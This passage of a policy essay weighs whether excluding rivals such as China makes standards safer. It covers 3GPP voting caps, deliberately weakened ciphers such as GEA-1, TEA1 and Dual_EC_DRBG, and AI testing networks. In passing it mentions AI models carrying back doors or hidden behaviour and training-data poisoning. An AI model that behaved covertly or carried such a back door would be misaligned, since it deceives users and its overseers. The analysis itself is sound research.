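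If 200 members vote, a proposal needs 142 votes to pass, so 59 opponents can stop it. A bloc with 30 percent of the votes can therefore block any proposal but can't pass one by itself.

3GPP partly deals with obstruction through "working agreements". If a small minority keeps opposing something that a substantial majority wants, the chair can let the work continue on the majority's terms. Any opponent can then demand a vote, and if the agreement gets less than 71 percent, the group has to undo the changes. Votes on technical questions are rare. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists only about 17 between March 2021 and May 2025, and nearly all the other ballots were for chairs and vice-chairs.

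A large company could once gain extra votes by registering many subsidiaries as members. Since February 2024, 3GPP's voting system has enforced a cap of 16 votes per corporate group in a ballot, with at most eight through any one regional partner.

| Where the 20 affiliates are registered | Votes before the caps | Votes now |
|---|---|---|
| All with the European partner | 20 | 8 |
| 15 with the European partner, 5 with the Chinese one | 20 | 13 |
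| 10 with each of those two | 20 | 16 |
| 7, 7 and 6 with three partners | 20 | 16 |

If other members cast 100 votes, the company's share falls from about 17 percent to 7 percent in the first case and to 14 percent in the last two. Spreading affiliates around the world therefore still increases its share, but only up to a point.

The caps apply to each corporate group, so they do not limit a country's total votes. 3GPP defines a corporate group as companies that share consolidated financial statements. Huawei, ZTE and Lenovo are separate groups, and China's three big state-owned operators probably are too. Eight Chinese groups with eight votes each would have 64 votes, enough to block a proposal in a ballot of 200. Members declare their own group, and a member that declares none counts as independent. Other members can see these declarations, which makes cheating risky but still possible.

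National blocs matter more in elections for chairs, because a candidate who doesn't reach 71 percent at first can win a later round with a simple majority. In 2025, 3GPP added rules on regional balance that address this. Each working group has one chair and up to two vice-chairs, and normally at most two of them may come from companies with the same regional label. A region that has held two of the positions for four years in a row is normally limited to one for the next four. The label depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by nominating someone through a European subsidiary.

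Secret ballots could also reduce pressure to vote with one's country. 3GPP already uses them in contested elections, but they are supposed to be exceptional for technical decisions. Critics could attack Lenovo only because they could see how it had voted. A secret vote on coding would have protected the company, but it would also have made a bloc harder to detect.

Other bodies could copy most of these rules. A government can also limit foreign companies' votes directly, as the EU does for some standards, but that treats members differently based on their home country.

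### Whether subsidies and pressure defeat the rules

Critics of this approach say that voting rules can't deal with a state that pays and pressures its companies. *How the West could win a technological ‘shadow war’ with China*, a 2020 op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, contrasted Washington's hands-off approach with Beijing's efforts to promote national champions, especially Huawei. ITIF reports that a US congressional commission worried in 2020 about coordinated votes, rewards for submitting contributions, tactics to inflate the number of contributions, and diplomatic pressure on other countries.

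This objection has some force. A vote cap does not stop a company from sending 50 engineers when its competitors send ten. Deciding by consensus may even favour that company, since its staff can attend every session, answer every email and keep arguing late into the night. Subsidies can also make equipment cheaper, which gives operators in third countries a reason to support the supplier's proposals. A company that fears a public backlash at home may vote against its own technical judgement without breaking any rule.

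The usual reply is that it is easier to pay for a large presence in a standards body than to win agreement there. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found Chinese representation "far from reaching a disproportionate level" and recommended that the United States spend more on its own technology. ITIF likewise found 3GPP's decisions mostly fair. It proposed tax relief for companies' spending on standards work, but warned that if Washington set priorities for American companies, it might lock in worse standards and encourage China to set more priorities for its own companies.

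American industry disagrees about whether to change the rules of international standards bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reviewed comments that companies and trade groups had sent to the US government. Four supported American efforts to revise the rules, and three explicitly opposed using rule changes to stop anticompetitive behaviour.

Subsidised research isn't necessarily bad for a standard. If the Chinese government pays for a better error-correcting code, users everywhere benefit, though Huawei's competitors may lose royalties. Subsidies threaten the standard itself only if they help a worse proposal win, which doesn't seem to have happened in the 2016 decision. Pressure on voters is more worrying because it can lead them to support a proposal for reasons other than its quality.

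The rules seem to have worked so far at 3GPP, which has hundreds of member companies, several strong competitors to Huawei, and engineers who can judge each other's proposals. A committee with only a dozen regular participants would be much easier to dominate, especially if most of them came from one country or depended on one company's business.

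## Whether closed standards have been more secure than open ones

Fair voting rules can stop a bloc from forcing through a proposal that others dislike, but they don't help if everyone votes for a text with a flaw nobody has noticed. Supporters of exclusion who say that a rival makes standards less secure may mean that its engineers could write a weakness into the text and exploit it later, that they could learn secrets from drafts and discussions, or that their presence could lend the rival legitimacy. For example, its government might tell foreign buyers that its products must be safe because its experts helped write the safety standard.

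The worry that a committee seat confers legitimacy is mostly political. A seat doesn't show that a company's products meet the standard, and buyers can ask for test results. Some buyers will mistake a seat for compliance, but the technical record can't show how much harm that does. The evidence on planted weaknesses and leaked secrets is better, especially in encryption, where researchers can measure how strong a design is.

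A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number, the key. An eavesdropper who knows how the cipher works can try every possible key, so designers make the number of keys enormous. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work.

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. One reason is that a user can change a key in seconds, while replacing the design inside millions of radios takes years. Designers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep a design secret, as long as security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

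### Two European ciphers with hidden weaknesses

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, ignored this warning in 1998, when its Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed a cipher called GEA-1 to protect the internet traffic of 2G phones and ETSI kept it secret. Six organisations spent 429 working days on the design. The cipher had a 64-bit key, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that it offered only 40 bits of security. Breaking it therefore took about 17 million (2²⁴) times less work than the key length suggested.

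The weakness in GEA-1 was almost certainly deliberate. Beierle and colleagues tried a million random variations of the relevant part of the design, and none came close to being as weak. ETSI had required the cipher to be exportable, and French law at the time relaxed some of its controls on ciphers that took no more than 2⁴⁰ attempts to break. Knight reported in *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* that the organisation behind GEA-1 had admitted weakening it.

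A full analysis took 23 years to appear, although two researchers had demonstrated an attack in 2011 without giving the details. In 2013 ETSI told phone makers to drop GEA-1, but Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, and all six still supported it. That put users at some risk even on networks that normally used a stronger cipher. After the researchers warned the industry, a phone certification scheme added tests to check that phones no longer supported GEA-1. ETSI also decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2, the somewhat stronger successor to GEA-1, according to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*.

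The gap between nominal and real strength was even larger in TETRA, a radio system that police, emergency services, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI published most of the TETRA standard in the 1990s but showed the ciphers only to approved parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted three of the ciphers from a Motorola radio. One of them, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

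The number of keys to try therefore fell by a factor of about 280 trillion, from 2⁸⁰ to 2³². The researchers needed 52 seconds to try them all on one graphics card. The table shows how long the same card would take for other key lengths, assuming the same testing time per key.

| Effective key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (TEA1) | 4.3 billion | 52 seconds |
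| 40 bits (GEA-1) | 1.1 trillion | 3.7 hours |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 28 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 7,100 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 septillion | 460 million years |

Attackers can divide the work among many cards, so even 56 bits is fairly weak today. Ten thousand of these cards would need about a day.

The public didn't learn about TEA1's short key for about 28 years. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that SAGE had designed TEA1 to meet export controls, with some help from government authorities. The TETRA committee didn't know about the short key until SAGE delivered the cipher. ETSI said radio makers knew and could have told their customers.

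Export rules may explain why TEA1 was weak, but they don't explain why ETSI hid the weakness. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that a key openly described as 32 bits would have met the same rules. According to a talk description published by C3VOC, companies could freely export ciphers of up to 40 bits at the time, so TEA1 was apparently 256 times weaker than the rules required.

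The secrecy probably did more to keep out researchers than to keep out spies. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a presentation from the researchers' own company, Midnight Blue, judged that the most capable adversaries already had the specifications, through theft or through manufacturers in their own countries. Hytera, which makes TETRA radios, is a Chinese company.

Secrecy didn't make every TETRA cipher weak. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, which European police use, or in TEA3, its export version. When Alich and colleagues studied TEA3 more closely, they found some strange design choices but no practical attack. One of TETRA's two most serious flaws, which let an attacker imitating a base station decrypt messages, did not depend on the secret ciphers, and researchers could have found it in the published standard. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy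 around TETRA's security discouraged people from looking.

ETSI changed course slowly. ETSI (2023) first recommended end-to-end encryption and new ciphers, which it had introduced in 2022, as a remedy for TEA1. It had kept the new ciphers secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments. In November ETSI (2023) announced that its TETRA committee had agreed to publish all the ciphers, old and new, because public scrutiny can uncover flaws before a cipher comes into wide use. Its annual report, ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE)*, repeated Kerckhoffs's argument that good ciphers should remain just as secure if they become public. The new ciphers were published in 2024, so buyers can now find out that one of them, TEA7, has an effective strength of only 56 bits.

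The end-to-end encryption was sometimes weak too. Heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reported that in 2025 the same researchers found a product for Sepura radios that reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. This encryption wasn't part of ETSI's standard, but non-disclosure agreements had again made it hard for outsiders to check.

Experts trusted by European governments weakened both GEA-1 and TEA1 to satisfy export rules, and there is no sign that a rival state was involved.

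### A back door from a trusted agency

The best-documented case of sabotage in a security standard also involves a trusted participant. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator, a program that produces the unpredictable numbers computers use to make keys. If an attacker can predict those numbers, even a long key offers little protection. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, supplied the design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published it as part of a standard in June 2006.

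The Dual EC random number generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could keep a secret number linking them, and anyone with that number could predict the generator's later output from a small piece of earlier output. A public method for choosing Q would have made this much harder. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, an industry engineer, replied that the NSA had rejected such a method and that he wasn't allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

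Outside researchers spotted problems quickly, even though NIST's documents didn't name the NSA as the designer. In March 2006, three months after NIST released a draft, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output wasn't random enough. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the design could contain a back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number needed to use it, and kept the generator in its standard.

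Many experts then assumed that nobody would use the generator. But the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a software library, according to Reuters, and dozens of other commercial libraries included it. In September 2013, newspapers published evidence from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had planted the back door. NIST advised against using the generator within days and removed it from the standard seven months later.

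The back door also helped a rival. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) cites a Bloomberg report about the American company Juniper, which had used the generator in its network equipment. In 2012, a group linked to the Chinese government changed the generator's parameters in that equipment, which let someone else decrypt supposedly private traffic.

ISO's formal procedure didn't stop the back door either. In 2003 ISO was already working on a standard for random-number generation, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The American delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2005 ISO published a standard that contained the generator. Bernstein and colleagues call this a takeover. Bernstein has fought the US government over encryption since the 1990s, but the description seems fair given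 the drafts and votes.

NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the generator and found no evidence of it. Kostyuk and Landau think NIST would have reached a different answer if it had asked whether anyone could have corrupted it. That second question is also more useful for dealing with a rival, because reviewers can often answer it from the standard's text without guessing anyone's motives. They can also refuse any unexplained number, whoever proposed it.

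NIST already had a better model in the public contest it had used to choose AES, now one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Researchers attacked each other's entries and broke one, from Deutsche Telekom, almost immediately. Two Belgians won, and the NSA later approved their cipher for protecting classified American information.

After 2013, NIST began to require that suggestions for proposed standards be made in writing, and promised to say so whenever the NSA helped with a design. It also hosted researchers from abroad and more than tripled its staff of cryptographers, which had numbered only four when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Most cryptographers came to trust NIST again. When it asked for ciphers that could resist quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries.

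The NSA itself had more trouble regaining trust. In June 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, and the United States later proposed them for a joint ISO and IEC standard. Researchers could study both designs and found no back door, but experts from several countries, including American allies, felt the NSA hadn't explained its choices well enough. The NSA withdrew the weakest versions, but the committee still rejected the ciphers in 2018. A different ISO and IEC committee adopted them for radio tags later that year.

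It was reasonable to be suspicious of the NSA after Dual_EC_DRBG, and publishing the designs didn't remove that suspicion. Supporters of exclusion could argue that this shows why a contributor's identity matters. But the committee didn't need to expel the Americans. It asked for an explanation, found it inadequate and voted no, as it could do with a Chinese proposal. The main drawback of this caution is that the two ciphers it rejected may have been good.

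### ZUC, a Chinese cipher under open review

China wanted a home-grown cipher in 4G networks, and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed one called ZUC. 3GPP already had two ciphers for 4G and could have refused a third, but it had SAGE, the ETSI group that had designed GEA-1 in secret, evaluate ZUC. This time SAGE brought in outside academics alongside its own experts, and in 2010 the design went out for public comment.

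In December 2010, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reported a flaw in how ZUC started up. Two different messages could get the same scrambling sequence, which can reveal information about both. Researchers at the French government's cybersecurity agency found a separate weakness in a companion algorithm that detects altered messages. The Chinese designers changed both algorithms, using a repair the Singapore team had suggested for ZUC, and 3GPP adopted the new versions in September 2011.

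Nobody has shown that either flaw was deliberate, and both would have hurt Chinese users too. The reviewers didn't need to know, because a repair works equally well whether the flaw was a mistake or sabotage. 3GPP also limited the remaining risk by making ZUC optional, so phone makers and operators outside China don't have to use it.

ZUC was unusually easy to review because it was a short mathematical design that many cryptographers wanted to break. 3GPP receives many other security proposals, and most are less interesting. Huawei reported submitting 385 proposals on 5G security in 2019, more than seven a week. No other company submitted as many, according to SESEC, which relied on Huawei's data.

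With that much to read, reviewers could more easily miss a small planted flaw. The count also suggests that the group would lose a good deal of work by excluding Huawei, though a company that counts its own contributions has a reason to make them look important.

### What is worth keeping secret

Secrecy is easier to justify when the aim is to stop a rival from learning something. Kerckhoffs's principle is about designs, but standards work sometimes involves other information that loses its value if the wrong people see it. A teacher can publish the syllabus and the marking scheme, but an exam is useless if students have already seen the questions, and the same is true of some AI safety tests.

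There is also good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is repaired. Meijer and colleagues told ETSI about the problems in TETRA in early 2022 and waited until the summer of 2023 to publish them. Even then they left out some details of one flaw. Beierle and colleagues also warned the industry before publishing their work on GEA-1. In both cases, the temporary secrecy gave manufacturers time to protect their customers.

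Rival manufacturers may need these warnings too. One of the phones that still supported GEA-1 was a Huawei model with a chip from HiSilicon, the company's chip business. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, informed the affected chip and phone makers. Excluding Huawei would have left its customers exposed, including those in Europe.

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. A warning to a Chinese company may therefore reach the Chinese state long before a fix reaches users. This is probably the strongest security argument for treating a rival's companies differently. It justifies keeping them off some early warning lists, or warning them later, but not excluding them from the ordinary drafting of standards.

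Classified information is harder to handle. During the AES contest, people at NIST worried that the NSA might privately report a classified weakness in one of the entries. NIST could hardly have rejected that entry without explaining why, but explaining would have revealed the secret. In the end, the NSA made no such report.

Classification can also conceal sabotage. When people asked about P and Q, the NSA said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". A standards body can't tell from such an answer whether the reason for secrecy is good or bad. If a government can't explain a requirement to the group writing a public standard, it may be better to put the requirement in a separate government specification.

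Even a justified secret is hard to keep when many organisations share it for a long time. Suppose 50 organisations know a secret design and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that it stays secret for 25 years is 0.99¹²⁵⁰, or about one in 290,000. If five such organisations share details of a flaw for one year, the chance that the details stay secret is 95 percent. Secrecy therefore suits test questions and unrepaired flaws much better than a cipher used in millions of radios.

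### Closed authorship and closed publication

GEA-1 and TEA1 are hand-picked cases, so they don't establish that open standards are more secure. Researchers choose to study suspicious systems, and a secret cipher that never fails rarely makes the news. Nobody has compared a representative sample of open and closed standards.

Counting known flaws wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a group of open standards and a group of closed ones each contain ten serious flaws, and researchers find eight in the open group and two in the closed one. The open standards would appear four times worse, although the closed ones would still contain eight unknown flaws and the open ones only two.

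Open standards can also contain serious flaws for a long time. In 2017, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium revealed one in the Wi-Fi security standard that ISO had chosen over China's WAPI. The flaw had been there for 13 years, in a text that anyone could obtain and that thousands of engineers had used. Publication makes review possible, but somebody still has to review the standard, and the standards body has to act on the results. NIST took more than six years to remove Dual_EC_DRBG after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

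Excluding rivals restricts who may write a standard but usually leaves the finished text public. The EU's proposed ban on high-risk suppliers, for example, wouldn't require anyone to keep the resulting standards secret. GEA-1 and TEA1 are therefore good evidence against secret designs but only indirect evidence against exclusion. A standard written by allies and then published could still get much of the scrutiny that ZUC received.

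Exclusion might still weaken that scrutiny. The excluded experts could read the published text, but they would have less reason to report a flaw and no seat from which to propose a fix. They would also see the text later, when flaws are harder to fix. For example, GEA-1 was still in new phones five years after ETSI banned it.

Whether excluding a rival makes a standard safer therefore depends on how much good review the standard loses. Suppose ten organisations, one of them the rival, write a standard. The rival has a 10 percent chance of planting a serious flaw, and each of the other nine has a 1 percent chance.

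| Situation | Chance that a planted flaw survives |
|---|---|
| Rival included, no effective review | 17.8% |
| Rival excluded, no effective review | 8.6% |
| Rival included, review catches 80% of planted flaws | 3.7% |
| Rival excluded, review still catches 80% | 1.8% |
| Rival excluded, review catches only 60% | 3.5% |

In this example, good review helps more than exclusion does. Doing both is best if exclusion doesn't weaken review, but almost all of the extra benefit disappears if reviewers catch 60 percent of flaws instead of 80. The figures are invented, and the result would favour exclusion more for a government that thinks its rival is much more likely to plant a flaw, or whose rival contributes little to review. Exclusion is most likely to improve security when a standard is long and complicated, few people check it, and the rival's experts aren't among its best reviewers.

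## Who is shut out of AI safety and cybersecurity standards today

At the end of 2026, China still belongs to the formal international bodies that write AI standards, but not to a smaller network of government institutes working out how to test advanced models. The EU's proposed ban on high-risk suppliers would go much further, but it isn't law, and EU governments have reportedly dropped the part that would have let the European Commission name risky countries. Exclusion in AI safety today is therefore mostly of the weakest kind, in which a rival isn't a member of a group.

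### China in the open international bodies

China's national standards body has the same formal rights in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI as any other participating member. Chinese companies and officials are also active at the ITU, where people from Huawei have chaired groups on AI.

On 24 November 2026, China's government standards agency announced that the country had led development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of these are foundational and cover areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing.

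The count is decent evidence that China does a lot of work in the open bodies and that other countries let it lead. For example, any of these standards that ISO published needed support from at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who voted. A project's leaders also have a good chance to shape its early drafts.

The number of standards is much weaker evidence of influence over AI safety. About 63 percent of the standards are for particular sectors, and a standard for smart water management counts as much as one for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. If a third of the foundational standards concerned security and trustworthiness, that would be about ten of the 78. Xinhua's report doesn't list the standards, name the organisations that adopted them or give figures for other countries. "Leading" a standard could mean anything from writing most of the text to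 organising a group in which others wrote it. It is also impossible to tell from the number whether anyone outside China uses the standards.

In one project that bears directly on safety, China and several other countries developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and "poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. By the agency's own description, it is the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. A proposal still has to survive other countries' comments and votes, but the project shows that excluding China from one group doesn't stop it from working on AI safety standards.

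### A network of institutes without China

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of a series of summits that China attended. The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments launched the first two institutes. Despite fierce opposition to inviting China, a vice minister and a group of academics from the country attended. China signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive network" for research on the safety of advanced AI, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts.

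Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in South Korea in May 2024, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments there. But China wasn't among the governments that agreed to build a network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals.

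DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found the reason for China's absence unclear and reported three explanations that observers had discussed privately. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. China may have been slow to create an institute because its bureaucracy had no model for one. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

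All three explanations could be partly true, but they don't all describe exclusion. China was shut out if the organisers invited only friendly countries, but not if it had no institute to send. The fear of embarrassment falls somewhere in between, because a government that expects to be rejected may stay away without anyone rejecting it.

China's lack of an AI safety institute was a reasonable explanation for its absence from the network in November 2024. That explanation became less convincing in February 2025, when China launched an equivalent, and the network still had the same ten members in 2026. But India has also set up an institute and isn't a member, and Western governments don't treat it as an adversary. A country's absence therefore doesn't prove that it was deliberately excluded.

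At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", but the focus on measurement brings the network closer to the work of a standards body.

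The network's members completed their first guidance document around the time of their 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It gives outside testers advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting a model's best performance, and keeping useful logs. The advice on comparability covers the settings used to run a model and the criteria used to score its answers. In the earlier example, choices like these made the same model score 20 percent in one laboratory and 89 percent in another.

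The guidance is public, so a laboratory in Shanghai can use its methods as easily as one in London. But China doesn't get to help shape the text, and the network misses any mistakes that Chinese testers might have noticed.

The United States seems to have had a large influence on the guidance. NIST (2026), the American agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of the institute's efforts, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST has a reason to stress its contribution, but AISI also names an American document as the most notable one the guidance builds on. NIST added that its institute would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

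An American draft could therefore become the agreed view of the network's ten members and reach ISO nearly finished, and only then would China get its first formal say. But the network couldn't force the proposal through. In the earlier example of a committee with 30 participating members, a draft needs 20 yes votes if everyone votes. The network could supply at most nine, because the EU as a whole has no vote at ISO. Other EU countries might well vote the same way, but the proposal would still need support from some countries that hadn't helped write it.

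### CnAISDA, China's counterpart

China presented its equivalent of an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 alongside a global AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a group of eight existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a government think tank. Its listed phone number and address are both at Tsinghua.

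Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the most detailed study of the association. They found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed to have the Chinese government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear.

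This makes CnAISDA an awkward fit for a network focused on measurement. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would probably have to work with one of CnAISDA's members. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all test models, but Singer and colleagues found that the quality of those tests was sometimes hard to judge.

The two sides may also mean different things by a safety test. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Some of the association's members test whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, much as Western institutes do. They also test for outputs that the government thinks would damage China's image. If a test had 90 questions about politics and 10 about chemical weapons, a model that refused every political question and answered every weapons question would score 90 percent. A foreign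 regulator would need to see the two results separately.

Supporters of exclusion have a more serious reason for caution about one member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development. The center belongs to the industry ministry and also does work for the military industry, including testing services. A Western government could reasonably refuse to share dangerous test questions with an association that includes it. This concern doesn't apply to guidance that the network publishes anyway.

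The evidence suggests that CnAISDA is more an attempt to join the existing system than the start of a rival one, though critics of exclusion could see it as the latter. DigiChina interpreted the launch as a sign that China still wanted to be included. Singer and colleagues note that Beijing usually prefers to discuss such matters at the United Nations, so creating a body for talks elsewhere was a step towards the Western approach. With WAPI and TD-SCDMA, by contrast, China built its own technology and required or pushed companies to use it.

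Singer and colleagues also think the Communist Party supports CnAISDA mainly to gain a role in global discussions, and that the Party's immediate priority is economic growth. If so, excluding CnAISDA for many years could weaken the Chinese experts who worry most about catastrophic risks, since access to those discussions is a large part of what they can offer the Party. But if China values membership mostly for prestige, its participation might produce little useful work on safety.

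A mid-2025 paper predicted that direct contact between CnAISDA and the United States would be particularly difficult, citing uncertainty about the American institute's future, the US administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. The American institute has survived, but its current aims make it look more like a competitor to CnAISDA than a partner.

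### The American institute and its unpublished framework

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISSI's tasks include testing commercial models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also examines "adversary" systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. Internationally, it should guard against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of standards for superintelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In March, before the latest name change, NIST (2026) already listed tracking competition with China among the institute's aims.

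A country can want to dominate a standard without breaking a standards body's rules, and China's government also celebrates the number of standards it leads. But openly seeking dominance is hard to reconcile with the WTO principle that standards work should favour no particular country. It may also make third countries wonder whether an American testing method is the best available or the one that suits American companies.

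The institute's independence matters for the same reason. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI's officials, who work for the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Foreign governments rely on the institute's results only if they believe those results are free of political influence. Reporting to the White House makes that harder to believe, even though it doesn't prove interference.

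American work on AI testing is partly open and partly closed. NIST announced that CAISI is inviting public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. Outsiders can therefore read the draft and point out mistakes before it is final.

The White House has been much more secretive about its own framework for testing advanced models. On 3 August 2026 it announced that it had completed the voluntary framework, but it didn't publish the document, the measures used or the date when companies would start following it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

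Keeping the framework unpublished shuts out far more people than a ban on Chinese experts would. Unless Washington has shared it privately, the British, Japanese and Korean institutes can't read it, even though they belong to the same network as CAISI. If a British regulator learned that a model had passed the American tests, it couldn't tell whether the testers gave the model one attempt at each task or ten, or what score counted as a pass, so it would have to trust the result or test the model itself.

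Some test questions need to stay secret, but a government can still publish its general method and pass marks. The Canadian institute similarly recommends, in a post summarised by AISI, that evaluators clearly explain a test's purpose and method and withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons and ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

### Article 100 of the EU's draft Cybersecurity Act

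The EU has considered the most explicit exclusion. Under Article 100(4) of the European Commission's January 2026 proposal, high-risk suppliers couldn't help develop or decide on European cybersecurity standards, obtain European cybersecurity certificates, become accredited to assess other companies' products, or certify people's cybersecurity skills. They also couldn't bid for certain public contracts or take part in certain EU-funded projects.

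The standards clause covers work "in the area of cybersecurity", so its effect on AI safety would depend on how broadly officials interpreted that phrase. A standard for protecting a model from hackers would presumably count, but a form on which developers describe their training data might not. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could be classified either way, since it concerns cybersecurity but doesn't make the model more secure.

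Under the draft, the Commission would have to consider several kinds of evidence before naming a country. The first is any law that forces companies to report software flaws to their government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China's 48-hour reporting rule appears to fit that description closely. The other evidence includes a lack of independent courts or democratic controls that could correct the problem, and a government that won't help stop hacking campaigns run from its territory.

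The ban on standards work is in one respect stricter than the ban on equipment. Article 105 lets a company from a named country ask for an exemption to keep supplying equipment or bid for public contracts, but the company must show that it has dealt with the risk of interference by its government. The article offers no such exemption for standards work. A Chinese router maker could therefore convince the Commission that its routers were safe enough for European networks and still be unable to join the committee that writes the security standard for routers.

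The draft also leaves it to the "authorities in charge" of each procedure to check who is a high-risk supplier. It is unclear whether a private body such as ETSI, which has more than 900 members in 64 countries according to Help Net Security, would have to investigate who owns its members. ETSI could use the Commission's lists of high-risk suppliers, but the Commission would draw them up for equipment bans, and they might not cover every company that attends standards meetings.

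#### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission argues that the security of a supply chain now depends on the supplier as well as on whether the product is technically sound, because a foreign government might pressure the supplier or Europe might find it hard to replace. EU governments had accepted part of this argument before the proposal. The Council of the European Union (2026) recalls that their earlier conclusions highlighted the danger of other states' undue influence on suppliers.

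This reasoning is stronger for equipment than for standards. A company that has sold millions of routers can send them a harmful software update overnight, and the buyers may not notice. An engineer who wants to weaken a standard has to do it in a text that competitors and government experts can read before it takes effect. Sabotaging a standard sometimes works, as it did with the NSA's random-number generator, but it is harder and slower. The Commission's concern about laws on reporting flaws is a better reason to leave Chinese companies off early warning lists than to exclude them from drafting standards.

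#### What the European standards bodies want instead

ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, the three organisations the EU recognises for writing European standards, all raised concerns about the ban but asked for different things.

ETSI opposed any general ban in EU law. It wants to decide on restrictions case by case with the Commission, and argues that its rules already allow this. It also pointed out that a supplier barred from European standards work could still help write the international version of the same standard at ISO, the IEC or the ITU. The supplier might then have more influence over the final text than Europe.

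CEN and CENELEC (2026) took a milder position in their published summary, asking the Commission to begin a dialogue with the three organisations about the exclusion of high-risk suppliers. *Standardisation for the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), from CEN's German member DIN, was blunter and called for deleting the reference to standards from Article 100(4)(a).

DIN argues that existing safeguards are enough. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and national security agencies can already join standards committees and object to anything dangerous. If they fail to persuade the others, ENISA can write its own specification, and the Commission can refuse to list the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Without that listing, a company can't use the standard to claim a legal presumption that its product complies with EU law.

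These safeguards would work well against a proposal that experts recognised as dangerous, but much less well against a flaw nobody noticed, because the Commission would have no reason to refuse the standard. DIN's argument therefore depends on governments sending enough capable reviewers to the committees. The proposal might help, since it would increase ENISA's budget by more than 75 percent and give the agency a larger role in standards work.

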